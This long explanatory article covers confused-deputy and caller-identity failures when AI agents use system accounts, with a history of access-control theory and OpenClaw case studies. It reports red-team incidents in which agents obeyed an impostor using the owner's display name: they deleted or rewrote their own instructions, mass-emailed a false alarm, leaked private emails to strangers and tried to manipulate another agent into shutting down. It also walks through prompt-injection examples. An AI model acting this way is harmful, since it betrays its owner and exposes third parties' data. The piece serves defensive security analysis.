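# Caller identity as a trust signal when AI agents act through system accounts

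## What a tool knows about its caller

Caller identity is who a piece of software treats as the sender of a request. Most business software relies largely on it to determine how to respond. A payroll system, for example, shows employees their own payslips, managers their team's salaries, and the finance department everything. This works well as long as the sender of a request is also the one who wanted it. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which tools to use and in what order, separate the two. An agent often accesses a company's databases through an account with broader permissions than the person or document that prompted it.

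### One request, four systems

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a sales manager with eight people under her asks her company's AI assistant for her team's salary table. Company rules let her see only those eight salaries. Her request passes through the assistant application, the agent and a tool server before it reaches the database.

| Hop | What arrives | Who the caller appears to be |
|---|---|---|
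| Manager to assistant application | A sign-in through the company login page, then her message | The manager, by name |
| Application to agent | Text: standing instructions, her message, perhaps her name | Whoever the text names |
| Agent to tool server | A structured tool call, the name of the client software, sometimes an access token | The assistant, or the manager if a token names her |
| Tool server to database | A query and the server's own login | An account called "hr-reports" |

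The user's identity is known at the first hop but lost by the last. The database checks that the hr-reports account may read the salary table, then returns whatever rows the query covers. The user gets eight salaries if the agent wrote a query for eight people, or every salary in the company if it wrote one for everyone, and the database has followed its rules correctly in both cases. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the general pattern, in which the credential identifies the running software but not the user, so the final action is properly authenticated but not tied to what the user was allowed to do.

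The tool server in the example uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format through which AI applications find and use outside tools. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *server concepts* gives common examples, including servers for files, databases, code repositories and calendars. The agent sends the server a tool's name and arguments, and the server does the work and returns the result. The server needs access to the system behind it, so it usually holds that system's password or key. MCP servers are now widely used. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month.

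The information an MCP server receives about its caller depends on the setup. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, which abolished sessions, each request is self-contained and normally includes the client software's name and version. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that these details are self-reported and unverified by the protocol, and that developers should not rely on them for security decisions. Authorization is available for servers that clients reach over the web, but Model Context Protocol (2025) made it optional, and the 2026 text only recommends it. A server that communicates directly with a client on the same machine uses whatever credentials are set in its environment.

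Web applications have logged in to their databases through a single shared account for decades, mostly without trouble, because a programmer had written a filter into the code so that a page fetches only the rows that belong to the signed-in manager. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates an agent as worse than an ordinary software account in two respects. An agent composes its query afresh, from text the programmer never saw, and it can hand work to further agents, which adds hops to the table.

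### The terms, applied to the salary table

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorization determines what that caller may do. The login page authenticates the manager, and the rule about eight salaries concerns authorization. The database also authenticates and authorizes its caller, but it does so for hr-reports, not for the manager. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that each boundary a workflow crosses needs its own authorization decision, because the right to read a document doesn't necessarily include the right to send it anywhere. For example, the manager may be allowed to read her team's salaries but not to send them to an outside summarising service.

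A principal is a person, organisation, program or agent whose authority counts in an access decision. The manager, the agent and the MCP server are all principals, as is the company, which deployed the assistant and can forbid things the manager asks for. The originator is the person or content that caused the request. In the example so far, the manager is both a principal and the originator, so the distinction seems unnecessary.

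The origin of a request starts to matter once the agent reads content. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise a job application, and the application contains text that the agent treats as an instruction to fetch the salary table. In this case of prompt injection, the request originates with the applicant, who has no standing in the company, yet the database may receive the same query from the same account as if the user had asked for the table. Zhou and Zhang hold that a retrieved document can supply facts for a decision without having any authority to permit one. Surapani and colleagues propose that systems keep one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from, and consult both whenever an agent tries to use a tool. The applicant appears only in the second record, so a system that keeps only the first can't detect the problem.

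The hr-reports account is a service account, meaning an account for software, with its own credentials and permissions. Non-human identity is the wider term, which also covers API keys (secret strings that a program sends with its requests), access tokens, certificates and agent accounts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a developer typically creates a long-lived credential for a service account, embeds it in a configuration file and gives it standing permissions, and then nobody reviews it again. The same work cites surveys by the security vendor CyberArk that count several dozen machine identities for every human one in a typical enterprise. An analysis of 27 million non-human identities, cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), found 144 for every human one. The ratios probably differ partly because the sources count different things as identities.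 *AI Identity* also includes a figure more relevant to the salary request, which is that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right. The rest run them on shared API keys or on credentials inherited from human users.

Identity-tiered authorization gives different classes of caller, such as owner, member, guest and system, different powers. In the salary database, an employee might see only their own row, a manager their team's rows, and the human resources department every row. System accounts are often in the highest tier because the payroll run needs all the data. When the manager's request goes through an MCP server that uses a system account, it therefore gets that account's higher level of access, even though nobody decided to grant it to her.

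People disagree about how new this problem is. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats it as a return of faults that identity specialists have fought for decades, and treats existing standards as the foundation for fixing them. Otsuka and colleagues hold that extending systems designed for humans cannot solve it, and that identity for agents needs a design from first principles. The salary request supports NIST on the loss of the user's name, since tokens that carry a user's identity through to the last system already exist. It gives more support to Otsuka and colleagues on the question of what a request is for. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an ordinary permission such as "read files" does not record which task it is for, which documents matter or who may receive the result. The official work is still at an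 early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper.

### What counts as evidence of identity

A system can identify its caller from a statement in text, an identifier supplied by a platform, or a credential it can check. These differ in who can fake them.

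A statement in text is the weakest evidence of who is calling. The manager could type that she is the head of human resources, a document could contain the same sentence, or a chat account could carry the head's display name. Anyone whose words reach the agent can easily forge such a claim, and anyone can repeat it. A language model has trouble catching this because the user's message, the company's standing instructions and the retrieved document all reach it as text. Some claims of this kind look more official than they are. The client name in an MCP request has its own labelled field, but it is still only the sender's claim. *AIP* (2026) points out that the identities on "agent cards" in A2A, Google's protocol for agents that work with one another, are also self-declared and unverified.

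A platform identifier is better evidence of identity than a display name. When the manager writes in the company's chat system, the system attaches her account number to the message, and she cannot alter it by changing her display name. To forge it, someone would need control of her account or of the platform, or a way to reach the receiver without passing through the platform. The last route deserves the most suspicion, because a receiver that accepts an account number from whoever supplies one is only trusting text. Identifiers are seldom secret (an email address is on every message its owner sends), so knowing one doesn't prove who the caller is. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* applies this to the reference codes that servers issue to track unfinished work. A server must not treat possession of such a code as authentication, and it should tie the code to a user ID from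 a verified token, never to one the client provides.

Credentials are the things a receiver can check: passwords, API keys, tokens, certificates and digital signatures. A valid credential is hard to forge, but reusing somebody else's can be very easy. API keys and bearer tokens (tokens that work for whoever presents them) "do not prove identity", in the words of NIST, because any person or program that gets hold of one can use it. People also leave them in configuration files and logs. According to the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, requests with stolen tokens appear legitimate to the server that receives them. Some newer tokens also require the sender to prove control of a private key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

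Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload identity, a short-lived certificate for one running program, proves that a trusted process is calling but guarantees nothing about what the process will do next. The company could give hr-reports the strongest certificate available, and the database would still return the whole salary table on the job applicant's instruction.

### How the test fails

The cases show three failures, and some incidents involve more than one.

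An agent may inherit a powerful credential. For example, someone creates the account hr-reports for the monthly payroll run, which needs every salary, and a year later a colleague connects an agent to the same account because it already works. Anyone who can steer the agent can then use the account's access without having to deceive the database. According to NIST, it is just as common for people to run an agent on their own machine under their own user account, which lets the agent do broadly what they can do.

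Impersonating a privileged caller means acting so that the receiving system can identify only that caller. An attacker might use a display name, an email address that the system wrongly accepts as proof of identity, or a stolen token. Impersonation can also be part of the design. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that agents often operate websites through a browser as if they were the user, in a way the outside service cannot detect. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts for the user but remains identifiable as itself.

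The remaining failure can occur even when permissions are granted carefully and callers are named correctly. A request passes through an intermediary that the next system trusts, and that trust covers more than anyone has verified. The database accepts the MCP server's queries because the IT department installed the server. The server accepts the agent's calls because they come from the company's assistant. The assistant's developers relied on the database to check permissions. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a similar failure, in which a downstream service accepts a token on the assumption that the previous service has already validated it. The classic name for a program in the MCP server's position is "confused deputy". It has high privileges, and someone who lacks them gets it to use them.

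These failures need different fixes. Restricting hr-reports to the columns and rows the assistant needs would limit the damage from an inherited credential, but it would not stop a thief who has the head of human resources' token. Verifying every token would not stop the job application, because every token in that case is genuine.

Three questions help to tell the cases apart: whom did the system trust, who was the originator, and which check was missing? In the job application case, the database trusted hr-reports, and the originator was the applicant. None of the four systems checked whether the applicant had any right to see the salaries.

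## The 1988 compiler and the theory of borrowed authority

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about a lost billing file. Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a Fortran compiler kept in a system directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. Customers had no permission to write in SYSX, so the staff gave the compiler itself a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

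The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system correctly identified its caller as the compiler, which had the right to write in SYSX. Stronger proof of identity, such as a digital signature on the compiler, would have produced the same result. The file name came from a customer who had no right to the billing file, but nothing in the compiler's request to open the file showed where the name came from.

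### Why the compiler could not check for itself

Hardy considers the checks a programmer might add. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject any output file in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want output there. It could reject only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

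The output code was correct until someone granted the license for an unrelated purpose. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, the hr-reports account's broad access was harmless until somebody connected an agent to it.

Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The customer who started it lent it their own rights, and Tymshare added the license. The compiler should have used the license for statistics and the customer's rights for debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to use, and both applied to everything it did. This is ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to every request a program makes without the program specifying it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a summary of a 2003 paper by Miller and colleagues, defines a system without ambient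 authority as one in which a program must select the authority for each access. According to the summary, a system with ambient authority cannot prevent confused deputies.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. Under the customer's authority, the compiler's attempt to open (SYSX)BILL would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and permissions for things other than files needed separate mechanisms. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

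### Handing over the permission with the name

Most systems, then and now, protect an object with an access-control list, which records who may do what to it. When a request arrives, the system identifies the caller and looks it up on the list. A capability, by contrast, is a reference that a program cannot forge and that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The system doesn't need to know who is calling, because only a caller with permission can present the reference.

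In Hardy's capability version of the story, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for (SYSX)STAT, which it uses to write statistics, and for nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the file that should receive it, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. The customer has no capability for (SYSX)BILL to supply, and typing its name has no effect because the compiler no longer turns names into files. For the salary request, the manager's application would give the agent a reference to her eight rows, and the agent would have no reference for querying everyone's salary.

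Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of the machine's storage, but their capability systems turned out smaller than comparable systems with access lists because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. Hardy also warns that systems that added capabilities on top of traditional controls sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Companies that deploy agents will usually be adding capabilities in this way, since the databases and mail systems behind the agents already control access by account.

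### Checking everyone in the chain

The other classical answer is to keep the access-control list but let it name combinations of callers. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for this, developed at Digital Equipment Corporation. In this logic, principals make statements, and a request to read a file counts as a statement.

| Relation | Meaning | In the salary request |
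|---|---|---|
| A speaks for B (A ⇒ B) | If A makes a statement, the system may act as if B had made it | The manager's login session speaks for the manager |
| A quoting B (A \| B) | A reports that B made a statement | The agent reports that the manager wants the salary table |
| A and B (A ∧ B) | The statement counts only if both make it | The manager and the head of finance both ask |
| B for A | B acts on behalf of A, who has delegated the right to do so | The agent acts for the manager |

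Quoting is weak evidence because A may be mistaken or lying about B, while "speaks for" is very strong because it passes on all of B's authority. Delegation falls between them in strength and takes two steps. The manager first declares that the agent, when it quotes her, may speak as "agent for manager", and the agent then accepts. Lampson and colleagues require both steps because both parties contribute to what follows. They also make the delegation expire after a short time, say 30 minutes, after which the agent must ask her to renew it.

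An access list can then contain the combination. In the system that Lampson and colleagues built, one entry let accounting software on an approved machine read a file when it acted for a particular user. The entry gave no access to the software alone or to the user alone. A salary database with such entries would receive the query from "assistant for manager" instead of hr-reports, and could return eight rows. But the manager consents to the delegation, not to each query. The agent can then make any request in her name that the delegation allows, including one it read in a job application.

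Java offered a working example of checking a chain. Web browsers in the 1990s ran downloaded Java programs alongside trusted built-in libraries. When one procedure calls another, the computer adds a frame to a stack, which is its record of the calls still in progress. Java labelled each frame with the principal behind its code. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, set out the check that Java made before a dangerous operation such as opening a file. It went through the frames from the newest to the oldest and applied three tests to each:

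1. If local policy barred that frame's code from the resource, Java refused.
2. If the frame had deliberately switched on its privilege for the resource, Java allowed the access and stopped searching.
3. If the frame had deliberately switched the privilege off, Java refused.

If no frame settled the matter, Netscape's version refused, while Sun's and Microsoft's allowed the access.

Suppose a downloaded game calls the file library to open a private letter. Java checks the library, which has permission, and then the game that called it, which doesn't, so Java refuses. If the library needs to read a font file to draw the game's text, it can switch on its own privilege first. The check then stops at the library and the font opens. This is close to Hardy's two hats, except that a program that doesn't choose gets the weaker one.

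Wallach and Felten translated stack inspection into the logic of Lampson and colleagues. Each call makes the newer frame quote the older one, and a quoted permission counts only if every frame in the quotation has the right to the resource. They proved that this test gives the same answers as stack inspection and that the logic justifies every access the test allows. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the test never refuses an access the logic would justify.

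Java has since abandoned the mechanism. These checks relied on the Security Manager, which OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) marked for removal on the grounds that it had long since stopped being the main protection for Java on users' machines and was little used on servers. According to OpenJDK, the central permission check in Java 24 refuses every request.

Stack inspection also misses the influence of calls that have finished, which matters for agents. The stack contains only calls that are still running, so if a procedure chooses a file name and then finishes, the search won't find it even though its choice determines which file opens. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann call the model flawed in *Beyond Stack Inspection* and propose one that combines access control with tracking where information flows. The same problem arises with documents an agent has read. The call that fetched the job application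 is over by the time the agent writes its salary query, so stack inspection would miss any influence the application had on the query.

### The rule, worked on the salary table

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the confused-deputy failure as a rule about a graph. The points of the graph are users, agents, files and databases, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access the second. R is the set of all arrows. A request from a signed-in user that leads an agent to access a target is a confused-deputy failure when

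(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

Under this definition, the user lacks access to the target and the agent has it. Their example is an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives almost the same definition, using Hardy's compiler as its example, and explicitly requires that the deputy act because of the user's request.

The cautious remedy is to allow only what both the user and the agent may do, which is the intersection of their two sets of permissions. For the manager and the hr-reports account, the sets might look like this:

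| Permission | Manager | hr-reports | Allowed for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her team's eight salaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read everyone else's salaries | No | Yes | No |
| Approve her team's leave | Yes | No | No |
| Write to the payroll log | No | Yes | No |

A query for eight salaries succeeds, but a query for the whole table fails because it also needs the permission in the second row. The rule extends to longer chains. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation, so adding a link can only reduce the agent's authority or leave it unchanged. The design derives from macaroons, which are credentials that can carry extra restrictions but never extra rights.

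Applying the rule depends on attributing the query to the right party. Siu and colleagues classify the salary case as a failure of "source authorization", but their test for that property mainly checks whether an instruction came from an authenticated source, which the employee is. The part of their overall test that could stop the query compares the source of a tool call's contents with the call's destination. The query fails that comparison if the system attributes it to the employee, who has no arrow to the salary database, but passes if the system attributes it to the agent that composed it, which does have one.

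The rule also misses injected requests that stay within the user's rights. If the text in the job application makes the agent fetch only the eight salaries that both the manager and hr-reports may read, the intersection allows it. Siu and colleagues treat this as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an instruction from an unauthenticated source causing an action that does not serve the user's task. To apply this definition, a system has to know which input caused the action, which they describe as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

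### Services that need more rights than their users

In other cases the intersection is too strict. On a shared computer, no ordinary user may write to the file that holds everyone's password records, but the program for changing passwords may. The intersection of the two sets doesn't include the file, so under a strict rule nobody could change a password. The formal definitions also count every ordinary password change as a confused-deputy failure, because the user lacks access, the program has it, and the user's request causes the write.

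Hardy's compiler did this on every run. The customer had no right to write to (SYSX)STAT, but the compiler did, and the customer caused the write by running it. Under the conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a routine statistics entry and the destruction of the billing records are the same kind of event. They differ in who chose the file. Tymshare's programmers had fixed the name (SYSX)STAT in advance, whereas the customer supplied the name (SYSX)BILL.

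Practical designs therefore add exceptions. In Java, trusted code could switch on its own privilege. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), call the exception "endorsement", where a programmer marks a part of the program that knowingly acts on input from someone with fewer rights. In their version of the compiler story, a customer can legitimately influence the billing file by submitting a larger program, and the endorsed code makes sure that only a proper charge goes into the file.

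An exception is only as safe as the code it covers. A password program can check the old password and then change one record. The manager might want to compare her team's pay with the company median, which requires reading every salary. A tool that runs one fixed query and returns one number could reasonably have that right, but an agent that writes its own queries could use it to read the whole table.

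### A deputy with several capabilities

Capabilities stop the customer from pointing the compiler at the billing file, but they don't stop a deputy from misusing a capability it already has. Rajani and colleagues proved this for a small programming language. They count a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location an attacker cares about, the attacker either cannot affect what ends up there or could have written it there directly. Capabilities met this standard when the attacker had to supply the location, as in Hardy's story, but failed when the deputy already had a capability for the location and the attacker influenced what it wrote. One example in the paper corresponds to a web server that copies a visitor's text into a protected database.

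To exclude such cases, Rajani and colleagues had to keep privileged code from holding any capability that an attacker might want to misuse. They concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. The need for it counts against Surapani and colleagues' claim that the confused deputy "cannot arise" when components act only through references they have received. The claim is reasonable for an agent whose only references come from the current requester, but *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) points out that a program in a multi-step process may hold several unrelated authorities at once.

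The salary assistant could easily be such a program. It might hold the manager's reference to eight rows and another reference, used for a monthly report, to the whole table. If text in a job application leads it to use the second reference, every capability it uses is still genuine. The agent has selected the wrong authority, even though it made the selection explicitly, as the remedy for ambient authority requires.

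Tying each capability to a purpose would help, because the reference for the monthly report should then be invalid while the agent reads applications. *DelegateGuard* (2026) builds such a system but also proves that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. For example, if the agent is allowed to email a recruitment agency about a candidate, it can put salaries in the email.

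Rajani and colleagues offer provenance tracking as an alternative. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. The full version, which also tracks influence on the program's choices, prevented every confused-deputy attack in their language. This approach would be hard to use with an agent, because anything in a language model's context can influence anything it produces. A strict system would have to treat all the agent's output as untrusted once it had read one outside document.

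*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three let a developer limit which tools are available to an agent (the "capability gates" of the title), but by default none checks whether the specific values in a call, such as an account number or an amount, are authorized. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default path allowed a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The same call failed when Mellafe Zuvic added a list of approved accounts that the model could not change. Tymshare's operating system had the same flaw, because it checked that the compiler could write in SYSX but not whether the customer was allowed to choose that file.

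### What changes when the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler lacked only a way to specify which authority it was using. Its programmers knew that one part of the code wrote statistics for Tymshare and another wrote output for the customer, and capabilities let them assign the right authority to each part in advance. An agent chooses which authority to use while it is running, and an outsider's text can influence that choice. A "switch hats" call for changing authority helps little if the same text can also lead the agent to switch.

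The compiler also treated the customer's input as a file name and never as an instruction. Language models have no such boundary between data and instructions, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The NCSC compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and values separately, but the NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

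Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's decisions are probabilistic, whereas the compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time. An agent may ignore an injected instruction in nine tests and follow it in the tenth. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models with injected instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in 19%. Better models evidently help, but a company can't rely on a model's refusals for access control.

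The chain of authority is also longer with AI agents. Tymshare's customer, compiler and files were all on one system, which could have compared the customer's rights with the compiler's. An agent may pass work to other agents, each with its own permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks a second agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. According to the same work, language models are particularly prone to accepting such requests because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

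The Record, a security news site, reports that the traditional fixes for a confused deputy do not apply to language models. This is true of fixes that rely on the deputy to choose the correct authority, but not of limits that other software enforces. If a database is restricted to returning eight rows, the agent cannot get more by rephrasing its query. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises managing the remaining risk through careful design, and assuming that an attacker could do as much damage as someone with direct access to the agent's tools. If the salary assistant could read only the job application while summarising it, such an attacker could not reach any salaries.

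## OpenClaw: agents that took a display name as proof of ownership

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant. It connects a language model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, files, a web browser and a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), so the owner can give the assistant work by chat message. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates OpenClaw's first release to November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. The program gained more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks.

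People other than the owner can often message the assistant, so the system has to determine whether a message comes from the owner. In 2026, researchers found both the language model and the code around it using display names to do this, though any user can change their display name.

### A takeover through a private channel

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The researchers reached the agents by email and on Discord, a chat service organised into servers and channels. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine. It could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit every file in its workspace, including the files that held its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese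 company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Every agent had an owner, who configured it and kept administrative control, and everyone else was a non-owner. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, belonged to a researcher called Chris. When a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, Ash refused, stopped cooperating with that person and said such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused again.

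The non-owner, still using the name "Chris", opened a new private channel with Ash, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the warnings about this person. Ash accepted the non-owner as its owner, mainly because of the display name and the tone of the messages, and complied with a request to shut the system down. The non-owner then told Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, personality and records of past conversations, changed Ash's name, and reassigned administrative access by giving it new instructions.

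Shapira and colleagues call this a full compromise, but their descriptions of its extent differ. In their summary, Ash complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign access. In their screenshot captions, Ash began to prepare a shutdown and modified the files. Even in the milder version, someone with no rights over the agent rewrote its governing instructions.

As a partial fix, Shapira and colleagues propose writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which suggests that Ash had only a name to go by. If so, Ash's refusal in the first channel is less impressive, because it may not have known Chris's ID, only that this "Chris" had the same ID as somebody it had just turned away. Ash might not have resisted an impostor who started in the private channel.

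Ash trusted a non-owner's display name without comparing the sender's ID with a stored ID for the owner. The same trick worked again after the two weeks ended. A researcher posing as Chris told Ash about a made-up emergency involving a dangerous man and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

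### Requests from people who did not pretend

Non-owners often didn't need to impersonate anyone. Doug and Mira ran shell commands, listed and transferred files, and looked things up online for people who had no connection to their owner, Andy. They complied with most requests that didn't look harmful, even those with no evident purpose or benefit to Andy. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, after the person blamed Ash for a mistake and claimed that time was running out. When the person asked for the contents, Ash provided the full text of nine of the unrelated emails.

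The agents followed no consistent rule about who was entitled to what. Jarvis, another Kimi agent, refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but disclosed the number when the non-owner asked for the whole email. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy for a non-owner, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model and had the same owner.

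These agents seem to have judged requests by how suspicious they looked, but a harmless-looking request can come from someone with no right to make it. Each agent also had a single set of permissions and used it for whoever asked, much as Hardy's compiler used its license for any customer.

### What two weeks of attacks can establish

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. They reasoned, as people who test security by attacking systems commonly do, that one concrete counterexample proves a vulnerability exists. Their study found one when an agent with real tools gave a stranger control because of a display name, in an attack that required no technical skill.

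Several researchers tried to pass as the owner and failed before one succeeded. The team did not document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The study also doesn't show whether one model is safer than the other, because the reported takeovers involved only Ash and different agents faced different requests. We don't know whether Doug and Mira would also have been deceived through a private channel.

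The conditions were also unusually favourable to an attacker, because twenty researchers were looking for weaknesses and the agents had few restrictions on their tools. The findings are best read as a list of things that can go wrong. A more controlled experiment can help explain why a model might accept an impostor.

### Whether a model can tell who is speaking

A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of text, with markers that label each part by role: the user, the model itself (called the assistant), or a tool that returned data. These labels are meant to help the model give more weight to a user's request than to, for example, a sentence on a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tests whether models rely on the labels or on the style of the text.

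The experiment measures how strongly a model internally represents text as coming from a user or from a tool, which the paper calls "Userness" and "Toolness". It compares three versions of each conversation: one with every part correctly labeled, one with no labels, and one placed entirely inside the label for tool data, as an injected instruction would be in a real attack. If the model relied on labels, a user's words in the third version would score close to 0% on Userness and close to 100% on Toolness.

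Style drove the result across the models tested, so text written like a user's message could still register as one when labelled as data. Relabelling had even less effect on text in the assistant's style. The researchers tested this with each model's own writing, to measure how it perceives its own voice rather than a human's or another model's.

This may help explain why Ash gave weight to the tone of the impostor's messages, but the experiment concerns confusion between a user and a tool, whereas Chris and the impostor both wrote to Ash as users. A model that followed every role label would still need other evidence to tell them apart. The experiment also measures how a model represents text, and a model can represent text as a user's and still refuse to follow it.

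More obvious claims of authority were less successful in *Agents of Chaos*. One researcher sent an agent messages formatted as administrator overrides and configuration patches, and the agent rejected more than 14 variations, replying that such tags are only words in angle brackets. The agent probably rejected them because they looked like a well-known attack, whereas a message from "Chris" looks like routine work.

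### Agents that trust other agents

Agents also receive requests from one another, and one source on multi-agent risk discussed earlier holds that language models are especially prone to accepting them. *Agents of Chaos* offers only anecdotes on this point. In one, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The document was stored outside Ash's machine, where the non-owner could edit it at any time. After the non-owner added new rules, Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also shared the document with Jarvis unprompted, which could have extended the non-owner's influence to a second agent.

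Shapira and colleagues describe the email to Flux only as an attempt, so it shows that an agent can pass on an attacker's instructions, but not that the recipient will follow them. Trust between agents also did some good. Nobody had told Doug and Mira to coordinate, but after Mira moved the file that Doug had refused to move, they exchanged summaries of their work. Doug warned that the researcher was following the same pattern with both of them, and Mira agreed to stop complying with the researcher's file requests. But if Mira will change its policy because of a warning from Doug, an attacker who controls Doug could presumably use that trust to make Mira less careful.

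Flux read its own earlier messages in a Discord channel, concluded that a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. The messages were tagged with Flux's own user ID, so it misidentified the sender despite having the correct identifier. This is a good reason to have ordinary code compare identifiers before a message reaches the model.

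### The same mistake in ordinary code

OpenClaw operators can list the people who may talk to the agent in a setting called allowFrom, and the code for each messaging platform compares the sender with this list. A sender can't use flattery or urgency to get past this check, but on many platforms the code compared display names, which don't prove who the sender is.

Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned connections to messaging platforms. They attribute these to a single recurring root cause, code that made access decisions using sender details that can change. This explanation is probably too simple. Their detailed breakdown covers only the 35 such advisories in a February snapshot, and changeable names account for 13 of them. Another ten involved failures to verify that a message came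 from the platform, and the remaining twelve involved leaked credentials or injected content.

The developers had built in name matching deliberately. For convenience, their code for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service for organisations, accepted either a permanent ID or a display name. Their code for Telegram included an automated test confirming that the agent accepted people listed by username. The developers regarded this as a feature until somebody reported it as a vulnerability. They then changed the test to check that the agent rejects such messages. Telegram usernames are also risky because a trusted contact can give one up, and a stranger can then claim it and gain access to the agent.

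OpenClaw supported 15 platforms, each with its own code for checking senders, so fixing one left the others unchanged. A broader change, OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in (#24907)*, covered Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, Mattermost and IRC. It made OpenClaw match only stable identifiers unless the operator turned on the dangerouslyAllowNameMatching setting. The developers also had to correct several examples in their documentation that listed people by username.

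| Platform | Changeable detail that the code accepted | Stable identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Username | Numeric user ID |
| Nextcloud Talk | Display name | Account ID |
| Discord | Display name or tag | Numeric user ID |
| Slack | Display name | Member ID |
| Google Chat | Email address | User ID |
| Microsoft Teams | Display name or sign-in name | Directory object ID |

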